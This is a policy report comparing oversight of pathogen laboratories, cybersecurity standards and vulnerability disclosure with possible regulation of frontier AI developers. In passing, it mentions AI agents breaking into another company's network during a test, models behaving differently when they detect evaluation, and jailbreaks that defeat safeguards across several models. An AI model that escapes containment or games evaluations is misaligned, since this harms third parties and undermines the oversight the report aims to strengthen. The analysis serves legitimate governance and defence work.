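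An unverified norm therefore seems more promising for acts from which leading governments would gain little, such as helping a private group to make a pathogen. It would be a poor basis for limits on military AI, where each side would suspect the other of cheating and might cheat first. Governments might sign a broad ban now and plan to add inspectors later, but the BWC is a discouraging precedent. Its members began formally examining verification in 1991, and a single state can still block verification measures under their consensus rule. An AI treaty could avoid a single-state veto by letting a large majority add inspections, but some of the states whose membership matters most might then refuse to sign.

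## Oversight of dangerous pathogen research

The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, but many dangerous pathogens are in laboratories that study them for peaceful purposes. A laboratory developing a vaccine can still infect its staff, have a vial stolen or accidentally create a more dangerous virus, so governments also regulate laboratories. Klyman and Piliero want AI developers to assess risks in a similar way, and the AI company Anthropic borrowed from laboratory safety when writing its own rules.

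In the United States, biosafety levels determine how a laboratory contains an organism, and the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold the most dangerous ones. A separate review covers experiments that could make an organism more dangerous. All three could apply to a university team testing whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Two research groups published such experiments in 2012, after a long dispute over whether the results were too dangerous to make public.

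### Biosafety levels

The US government describes four biosafety levels in a manual called *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand-washing, no eating or drinking |
| 2 | Salmonella | Limited access; ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or fine droplets |
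| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone; suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets; a shower on leaving |

The right containment level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. Growing a bacterium in bulk may need more containment than identifying it in a patient's sample. The bird flu team would probably need level 3 with extra precautions.

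The manual is only advisory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sets conditions for the institutions it supports, but its current guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They would apply if the team edited the virus's genes, but might not if the team relied on natural mutation. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would extend the rules to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

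According to NIH (2026), institutions must currently report overt exposures immediately at biosafety level 2, and both overt and potential exposures immediately at levels 3 and 4. The draft would require them to report every incident at levels 3 and 4.

### Who may hold a dangerous organism

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed organisms and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. It has the force of law and applies to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, oversees those that threaten farming.

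Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explain how the programme works. H5N1 is on the list, so the university would go through these steps:

1. It applies to register for this particular virus and names an official who is responsible for compliance.
2. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people who will handle the virus.
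3. The university writes plans to prevent theft, prevent accidental release and respond to incidents.
4. Federal inspectors visit before granting the registration. They return for each three-year renewal and at least once in between, often without warning.

This can be slow. A senior laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers was facing a wait of a year.

Work with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, is subject to further requirements. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, describes intrusion detection systems, annual briefings on insider threats and assessments of whether each person is suitable for access.

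The programme also requires special approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving a listed organism resistance to a drug or combining parts of the two SARS coronaviruses. Making bird flu more transmissible is not one of them. The inspectors would therefore check whether the university could hold the virus safely, but would probably not decide whether the experiment was worth the risk.

### Review of gain-of-function research

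Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists use it to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. It is dual-use research because the same results could help someone make a weapon.

The rules for this research have changed twice in quick succession. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that a 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and suspended federal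 funding for work that might count as dangerous.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and is the policy that now applies. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

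- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The bird flu experiment could not get federal money because its purpose is to see whether the virus can infect new hosts and spread between them. If the team instead tested a vaccine against existing strains, and the virus might change along the way, the work would count as "potential" dangerous research. The team and a university committee would then weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the virus from becoming more dangerous. A new federal review body would examine the plan, normally within 90 days, and send a recommendation to the funding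 agency.

If the virus unexpectedly became more dangerous, the team would have to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the team failed to do so, the university could lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

The vaccine project could not start straight away, however, because the suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is working. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one passage (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH announced in late July that it was working with the rest of the government to put the policy into effect.

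Many microbiologists think the prohibited categories are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warns that the policy will impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and training.

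### Inspections and accidents

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The CDC did 119 alone, APHIS did 24, and the two did 53 together. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a count of 276 registered institutions from a few years earlier. If the number was similar in 2024, each institution was inspected about every 17 months on average, compared with once every 20 years for sites under the chemical weapons ban.

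The Federal Select Agent Program concluded that laboratories generally followed the rules in 2024 and that none of the few reported incidents seriously endangered the public or agriculture. The program was assessing laboratories that it regulates, and its conclusion relies partly on those laboratories reporting their own mistakes.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also judge the programme a success. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 institutions, when about 300 were registered. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval, found that 20 did, and refused eight. These figures show that officials used their powers, but don't measure how many accidents they prevented. The three experts interviewed for the study had all worked for the CDC and may have been biased in its favour.

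Warning a laboratory before a visit makes the inspection less useful. A review of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones, and two interviewees said laboratories tidy up when they know inspectors are coming.

Several well-known accidents happened because staff wrongly believed that a pathogen was dead. In 2004 a SARS outbreak that began at a Beijing laboratory infected nine people and killed one. Investigators suspected that researchers had failed to inactivate the virus before handling it under weaker containment. In 2014 one CDC laboratory sent live anthrax to others that were less secure, possibly exposing dozens of staff, though none fell ill.

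A year later, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground was found to have been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories for about a decade. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that Dugway ignored its own tests, which had shown that the treatment meant to kill the anthrax had not worked. Better doors and cabinets would not have prevented these accidents, because staff had decided that the material no longer needed containment.

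### Private laboratories and unlisted organisms

A private company with no federal funding would still have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program to run the bird flu experiment, but the July 2026 policy would not stop it. The policy only encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures, and it states that banning the research everywhere would take further legislation. Universities with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind once a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent rules.

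New rules on synthetic DNA have the same gap. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy's testing and penalties but notes that privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. The organisation wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier.

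The select agent programme covers private laboratories, but only for organisms on its list. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the programme to use a list. If the private company altered an ordinary seasonal flu virus instead of H5N1, it might not need to register, even if the result was more dangerous than many listed agents.

A list can also be hard to apply because biologists sometimes disagree on the boundaries between microbial species. By 2016, this uncertainty had led to the destruction of microbial collections in 13 documented cases.

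An alternative to regulating named species is to regulate dangerous traits. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council examined whether regulators could predict those traits from an organism's genetic sequence. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for decades, partly because the danger also depends on the host and on whether treatments exist. It suggested a database of worrying sequences that would prompt a closer look but not count as proof of danger.

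Canada regulates pathogen work using both a list of organisms and judgements about risk. Laboratories need a licence for a wide range of work with human pathogens, and those doing research must explain how they will control the risks, including those from altered organisms. Stricter rules apply to a short list of especially sensitive organisms, but work with these makes up only 0.2% of what Canada regulates. The new American policy also moves from lists towards judging the risk of each experiment, though only where federal money is involved.

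### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

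In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights and added filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was similar to handling an unfamiliar virus at a high biosafety level until tests show that a lower one is safe.

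Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new version relies less on a single scale of levels and more on thresholds for particular dangers and regular risk reports. For chemical and biological weapons, it distinguishes models that could help people make known weapons from those that could help them make new ones.

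A company can change its own policy in this way whenever the policy puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but a university cannot lower the standards for holding anthrax just because a rival university has done so.

### Risk assessment before release

Some laws already require part of the assessment that Klyman and Piliero propose. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law makes developers wait for a regulator's approval.

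The rules on pathogens are stricter. They barred the bird flu team from receiving the virus until inspectors had approved its laboratory. By the time an AI model is assessed just before release, employees may have been using it for months, and thieves could have stolen it.

### Licences and inspections for AI developers

Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing the development of a dangerous technology, whereas most licences cover only sale or use. They recommend that an AI licence, like the programme, apply only to the riskiest work, to spare ordinary developers the burden. They also suggest that government inspectors could do much of the checking if they had continuous training and advice from outside experts, although governments may struggle to hire inspectors because AI companies pay so well.

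They also recommend combining standard tests with case-by-case judgement. Standard tests are clear and catch known dangers, but a company could train its model to pass them, so regulators should keep them private and change them often. Some tests should also stay secret because a detailed test for a dangerous ability can show people how to build it. Inspectors should be free to investigate dangers that no test covers.

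Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest slowing or pausing development when nobody can reliably judge a model's risks, until better methods exist. They base this on the National Research Council's finding that some biological traits are too hard to predict. But the Council's committee was considering predictions from a genetic sequence, whereas a developer can test a finished model directly. The finding therefore supports caution about predicting what the next model will do more than it supports pausing whenever tests are imperfect.

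### Separating approval from shutdown

Klyman and Piliero also propose that one agency should authorise AI laboratories of concern and another should be able to shut them down. An official who has approved a laboratory may be slow to admit that the decision was wrong, and a separate agency would not have that problem. The United States made a related change in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

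The select agent programme does not follow this model, as the CDC and APHIS can both grant and suspend registrations. The 10 suspensions and revocations show that a single regulator can act against laboratories it has approved. Roles are even less separate in the review of gain-of-function research. Federal funding agencies set up the "independent third-party" body, officials sit on it, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision.

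If the powers over AI were split between two agencies, both would need experts who understood the same models, and such experts are scarce. Fewer would be needed if one agency issued licences and did most of the inspections, while a small separate body could order an emergency stop and would have to justify it within days.

Any such order would need to specify what must stop. A laboratory that loses its registration has to stop using the biological agent immediately. An AI company might have to halt a training run, disconnect its AI agents from the internet or withdraw a model from customers. Withdrawing a model could itself cause harm if hospitals or power companies depended on it.

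### Judging a new organism or model

A new virus's relatives usually give scientists a sensible starting point for choosing a biosafety level. In early 2020, laboratories treated the new coronavirus as dangerous before they had studied it closely, partly because they knew the related SARS virus. Relatives are an imperfect guide, however, because a small genetic change can alter how a virus spreads.

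A developer can also start from what a model's predecessor could do, but this gives only a rough minimum for the new model's abilities. To find the upper limit, testers have to look for each ability, and they may miss one if they use the wrong instructions or tools. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

The answer can also change after release, because models can gain abilities later, as Goemans and colleagues describe. An organism in a freezer does not itself become more dangerous when another laboratory invents a better tool, though the tool might let someone do more dangerous things with it. Developers therefore need to reassess their models regularly. The July 2026 policy similarly requires federally funded scientists to keep checking whether their research has become more dangerous than they expected.

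The policy generally exempts purely computational work from these controls, including most AI research in biology and the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government considers a threat. The controls apply once a funding proposal includes making a designed organism. This leaves scientists free to develop useful software, but relies on someone recognising the danger when a design reaches a laboratory.

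### Containing something people can copy

An escaped virus needs a host to spread, and health officials can sometimes stop an outbreak by tracing contacts and isolating patients, as they did in Beijing in 2004. Stolen model weights spread only when people copy them, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

An AI system can also cause harm without anyone stealing its weights. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face through a network connection. A sealed AI laboratory would need to control what its agents can send out as well as prevent theft of the weights, much as a biosafety level 3 laboratory controls airflow as well as entry.

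A laboratory studying Ebola never intends to give the virus to the public, while an AI company builds a model to give millions of people access to it. AI Safety Levels therefore need rules for public use, such as filters on dangerous requests, that are unnecessary in biosafety levels. Biosafety levels are a better fit for a model that the company uses only internally.

The accidents with live anthrax are a useful warning for developers deciding whether to release a model. Staff moved a dangerous organism out of strong containment because they believed a treatment had made it safe. A developer takes a similar risk if it releases a model believing that safety training has removed a dangerous ability, because users may be able to restore that ability with further training. Before release, a second team could try to undo the safety training, just as a careful laboratory tries to grow a treated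 sample to check that nothing in it is alive.

### Company assessments and outside review

Under the July 2026 policy, scientists are the first to judge their own research, and a university official certifies their judgement. Scientists know their work better than any regulator does, but they may lose a grant if they report a problem. The federal review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. If it selects statements at random, someone who files one false statement has at most a 25% chance of being audited on it, and someone who files four has at most about a 68% chance of being audited on at least one (1 − 0.75⁴). An audit exposes a false statement only if the auditors recognise the danger in the research.

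AI companies have the same knowledge advantage and a stronger incentive to find their products safe. A developer that delays a release can lose customers and its lead over competitors, and the employees who test a model work for the executives who want to release it. Dugway ignored its own results even though it faced less commercial pressure.

Outside reviewers would be harder to ignore, but they need time and access. An AI review that took 90 days, as the new biological reviews may, would use up about three-quarters of the four-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones. Companies would object strongly if foreign competitors did not face the same delay. Reviewers could shorten the delay by testing early versions of the model during training, then using the final weeks only to check what had changed.

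The outsiders would also need to examine the model without its safety filters, read the records of the company's own tests and publish their conclusions without the company's permission. If the company chose and paid them, they might hesitate to criticise it, so a regulator could assign them from an approved list and charge the company a fee.

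## Cybersecurity standards and flaw disclosure for AI companies

A thief who copies an AI company's model weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, so poor security at one company can harm people who have never dealt with it. Similarly, a break-in at a power company or hospital may hurt its customers more than it hurts the organization, which may therefore spend too little on prevention.

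Governments and industry groups have responded with cybersecurity standards that require organisations to adopt practices such as restricting who can log in, keeping records of access and testing their own defences. An organisation that neglects a required practice violates the standard even if nobody has ever broken into its network.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in the security rules of other US industries. Their cases include a government-enforced standard, an authorisation scheme for government suppliers and an industry-run certification.

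The enforced standard is NERC CIP, the Critical Infrastructure Protection rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. NERC is an industry body, and its rules were voluntary until Congress gave it power to penalise violations in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Cloud companies that serve federal agencies need authorisation from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Businesses that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard.

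| | NERC CIP | FedRAMP | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Industry volunteers, with approval from the federal energy regulator | The federal government | A council set up by the card companies |
| Who checks | NERC, through audits, spot checks and companies' own reports | Accredited assessors hired by the cloud company; officials review the results | Accredited assessors and automated scans; many small businesses assess themselves |
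| What failure costs | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Loss of authorisation, and with it federal business | Contractual fines or loss of the ability to take cards |

Regulators rarely impose the largest penalties. According to Power Magazine, NERC's enforcement programme had assessed about $47.8 million in penalties by the end of 2016. A single violation fined at the maximum rate would reach that total in 48 days. Mitch and colleagues found that overseers in most industries give a company time to correct a problem and punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations. But NERC may treat a large number of minor violations as a serious risk, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *NERC's enforcement power* (2019).

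The checks also have weaknesses. FedRAMP has been slow to approve new cloud companies, so some agencies have used unauthorised services. Some scanners that check PCI DSS compliance missed known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

### Whether compliance prevents breaches

Mitch and colleagues could not say which rules produce the best security, because organisations publish too little about their security performance. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, raises the same problem for the electricity grid. It asks whether any data support companies' assumption that their heavy spending on the standards has made the grid safer. ISE Magazine's *Utilities Focus on Compliance with NERC-CIP Cyber Standards* reports that, according to NERC, no security incident affected the grid's reliability in 2024.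 This does not show what would have happened without the standards.

The available studies suggest modest benefits. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, examined a US law that requires companies to assess their internal controls. In Westland's model, breaches were about 3% less frequent where one set of controls was effective and about 8.5% more frequent after an unfavourable assessment under a stricter section of the law. These are associations, and well-run companies may have both better audits and fewer breaches. In interviews reported in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), experts judged the controls in a basic British scheme generally effective against common attacks. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a count of breaches, and common attacks are not the main concern for a company when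 a foreign intelligence agency is trying to steal from it.

There is better evidence that companies neglect rules when nobody else checks. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own compliance with HIPAA, the law that protects patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department found the same problem among its contractors in 2019. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the health department had only 60 investigators, fewer than one for every 16,000 organisations. Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could visit all of them.

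Critics also say standards reward paperwork. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has a written policy and a record of staff training, but can't easily confirm that it could keep out a skilled intruder. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish the list.

Rules that specify a result give companies more freedom in how they achieve it. For example, a rule requiring a fence around the site would make little sense for a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. A rule requiring the university to keep intruders away from the chemicals would let it lock the building instead. But an inspector then has to judge whether the locks are good enough, and small organisations may struggle to write a convincing plan. A penetration test, in which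 hired experts try to break in, partly addresses these problems because it measures defences directly.

Publicity could put further pressure on companies, but Utility Dive reports that power companies have opposed naming those that break NERC's rules. They argue that publishing the names could help attackers and that confidentiality encourages companies to report their own violations.

### Adapting the standards to AI

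An early attempt to apply this experience to AI came from IAPS in October 2023. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argued that developers should never rely on a single safeguard, and described three ways to find gaps:

- A functional approach lists the jobs an organisation must do, such as guarding against dishonest staff, and the result each should achieve.
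- A lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage, from design to monitoring after release.
- A threat-based approach catalogues attackers' methods and matches them with defences.

They recommended starting with the functional approach, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had a risk framework for AI. But the framework lacked detail. NIST's general cybersecurity catalogue contains about 1,000 specific measures, and nothing similar existed for AI.

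Developers and governments have since adopted parts of this programme. Several leading developers have published security frameworks, the National Security Agency has issued guidance on deploying AI securely, and NIST has started a pilot project to draft AI standards faster. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. However, Mitch and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were still using a mix of standards and set different thresholds for stronger security.

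The researchers also compared 126 measures for protecting model weights, taken from an earlier RAND report, with existing standards. Several important measures had no detailed standard, including monitoring how software interacts with the weights, regularly trying to steal the weights as a test, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

Such a limit works because the weights are far larger than the text a model sends to users. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the site can send out at most one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second:

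- 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Even using all of the site's outgoing capacity, a thief would need more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice the theft. But if the limit applied separately to each of 1,000 servers, a thief who controlled them all could finish in about 17 minutes. The limit would therefore need to cover the whole site, and a busy site might need a higher one to serve its customers.

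### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to get AI developers to adopt such measures. The strictest is **enforced standards for high-risk developers**. Congress would authorise a regulator within the Commerce Department, and developers' duties would depend on how much compute they used to train their models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to write plans for resisting attacks by foreign states, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government experts try to break into their systems. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations would have yearly audits, and developers below that range would register their models and certify their own compliance.

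After a failed audit, a developer might get 30 days to fix a critical weakness. If it did not, fines could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of yearly revenue. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. The regulator could also suspend training or deployment, which would probably worry a leading developer more than the fines.

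**Authorisation for federal use** would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. A company would hire an accredited assessor, and officials would decide whether the company's security was good enough for the data its model would handle. This would close a gap. Federal agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developers do not have to apply the full security rules to the computers they build the models on.

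Under the third model, **an industry consortium would certify its members**. Developers would agree on standards, submit to outside audits and publish the results. Mitch and colleagues doubt that the consortium would have much power over its members, because they think even industry-led schemes such as NERC and PCI DSS depend on government-authorised powers. That is clearly true of NERC, but card companies can enforce PCI DSS through contracts because shops need to accept cards. Cloud providers or insurers might have similar power over AI developers if they required certification as a condition of doing business.

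The last model is **self-regulation with government support**. Companies would choose their own security measures, while the government helped write standards, shared intelligence about attackers, tested defences and vetted staff.

| | Speed | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | Slow, because they need a new law and detailed rules | High, with government inspectors and testers | Every developer above the threshold |
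| Federal authorisation | Faster, because it uses existing purchasing rules | Fairly high, though developers choose their assessors | Only developers that supply the government |
| Industry consortium | Fast only if rivals agree | Limited, because members help set and apply the rules | Only developers that join |
| Self-regulation with support | Some help could start at once | Low, because companies judge themselves | Only willing companies, and only some kinds of security |

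Mitch and colleagues expect enforced standards to provide the most security and to cost the industry the most. Their choice among the models depends on how dangerous they think a theft would be. If stolen weights could help someone cause a catastrophe, voluntary schemes have a weakness, since a thief can target a company that did not join. The government could introduce federal authorisation while Congress worked on a law, then use the experience to write better rules.

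Enforced standards can also become outdated or lapse. An independent review in 2020 found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The law behind the plants' standards expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce them.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Even a company that follows every standard will use software with undiscovered flaws. An outsider who finds one could publish it at once, which would warn users but also help attackers. If the outsider told only the software's makers, they might ignore the report. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the steps the company follows when its models find flaws in other people's software:

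1. **Private report.** Anthropic sends the software's maintainers an explanation of the flaw and, where it can, a suggested repair. If they do not answer within 15 days, it aims to involve an outside coordinator.
2. **Deadline.** The maintainers have 90 days. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension if a repair is under way. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.
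3. **Fix.** The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a patch and release it to users.
4. **Publication.** Anthropic tells the public about the flaw when the patch appears or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. After a patch, it generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers to repair a flaw before it becomes public. A shorter deadline makes more sense as AI improves, since attackers may soon find the same flaw with their own models. But it also gives maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, less time to write a repair that does not break something else.

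### When the flaw is in an AI model

A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but there are no equivalent lines to change for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The developer can filter the prompt or train the model further, but a reworded prompt may still work, and the training may change how the model answers harmless questions. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot make them install a corrected version.

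A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. For example, a researcher might find a prompt that defeats the safeguards of three companies' models but report it to only one. If that company blocks the prompt and publishes an account of the fix, attackers can learn from it how to approach the other two.

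Researchers who try to warn every company about a flaw have to fill in a different form for each. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Most do not systematically ask which version of a model the researcher used or how they accessed it, although developers need to know both. Some evidence is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated, and few forms explain what to do with it. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

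FLARE-AI is a single form that can send one report of a flaw to several developers, security agencies and databases. This would solve the problem of delivering reports, but the recipients would still have to agree on when to publish. If they waited until every model resisted the prompt that exploits the flaw, they might never publish. It might be better to announce the flaw and the affected models early, but withhold the prompt for longer.

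Public records of AI flaws are also small. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023. Public records of ordinary software flaws grow by tens of thousands of entries a year.

### The backlog of flaws found by AI

AI is meanwhile straining the disclosure system for ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to examine open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and lists some of what they find in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

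| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, about 12% (629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws). Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

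Timing explains part of the gap. By Garrity's count, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger after early September, so maintainers had only weeks to deal with many of them. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The project has therefore probably led to more repairs than the public figures show, but those figures still describe the burden on open-source maintainers fairly well.

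The main bottleneck in disclosure is human checking. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) notes that a model can write reports rapidly, but maintainers must still recreate the conditions for each reported flaw and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

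Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. That is far worse than 94%, though it covers only one project. The security firms also count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. That protects maintainers, but it leaves known flaws in the software for longer. Companies that search for flaws with AI could also pay for people to check and repair them, since finding flaws faster makes users safer only if someone fixes them. A reporting system for AI models would also soon receive more reports than people could handle, because software can generate and test thousands of jailbreaks overnight.

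### Harm without a break-in

Cybersecurity standards mainly protect an organisation's systems from unauthorised users. Ee and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model from attacks that use a model against someone else, and find that existing cybersecurity resources are more developed for the first kind. A company could pass every audit of its network while its model helped paying customers write malicious software. A competitor can also use an ordinary account for distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the company's model.

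Reducing this kind of harm takes other measures, such as assessing models before release, filtering requests and checking who customers are. RAND's enforced standards are meant to prevent misuse as well as theft, but most of their specific requirements concern the security of the developer's systems.

An AI agent is harder to guard against because the company itself gives it access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. Some precautions that companies take against dishonest employees would help, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records it cannot alter, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Limiting outgoing data would slow an agent or a person trying to steal model weights, but an agent can break into another company's network while sending very little data.

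Auditors would also have to test these precautions differently. To test a company's control over its agents, a penetration tester would start inside the network with an agent's permissions and try to get out, instead of trying to break in from outside as usual.

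## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases differ most in whom they bind and in how easily outsiders can notice a breach.

| Case | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Can others see a breach? | Why parties comply | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and weapons | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Often at declared sites, less often elsewhere | Help with nuclear power; reassurance for rivals | A warning to other governments, which decide what to do |
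| Cyber agreements | Theft of trade secrets; attacks on essential services | Governments | Partly, through victims and security companies | Fear of sanctions; better relations | Accusations, sometimes indictments or sanctions |
| Naval incident rules | Dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks | Two navies | Usually at once | Fear of collision and of the same treatment in return | Private review |
| Space law | Nuclear weapons in orbit; destructive missile tests | States, which also answer for their companies | Debris is easy to see, a satellite's payload is not | Restraint costs little; debris threatens everyone | Compensation for some damage, otherwise protest |
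| Biological and chemical bans | Weapons, partly defined by purpose | States | Sometimes for chemical weapons, rarely for biological ones | Stigma; limited military value | Loss of voting rights, or referral to a Security Council that may be deadlocked |
| Pathogen laboratories | Listed organisms and risky experiments | Laboratories and scientists | Inspectors can, the public seldom can | They need registration and grants | Loss of registration or funding |
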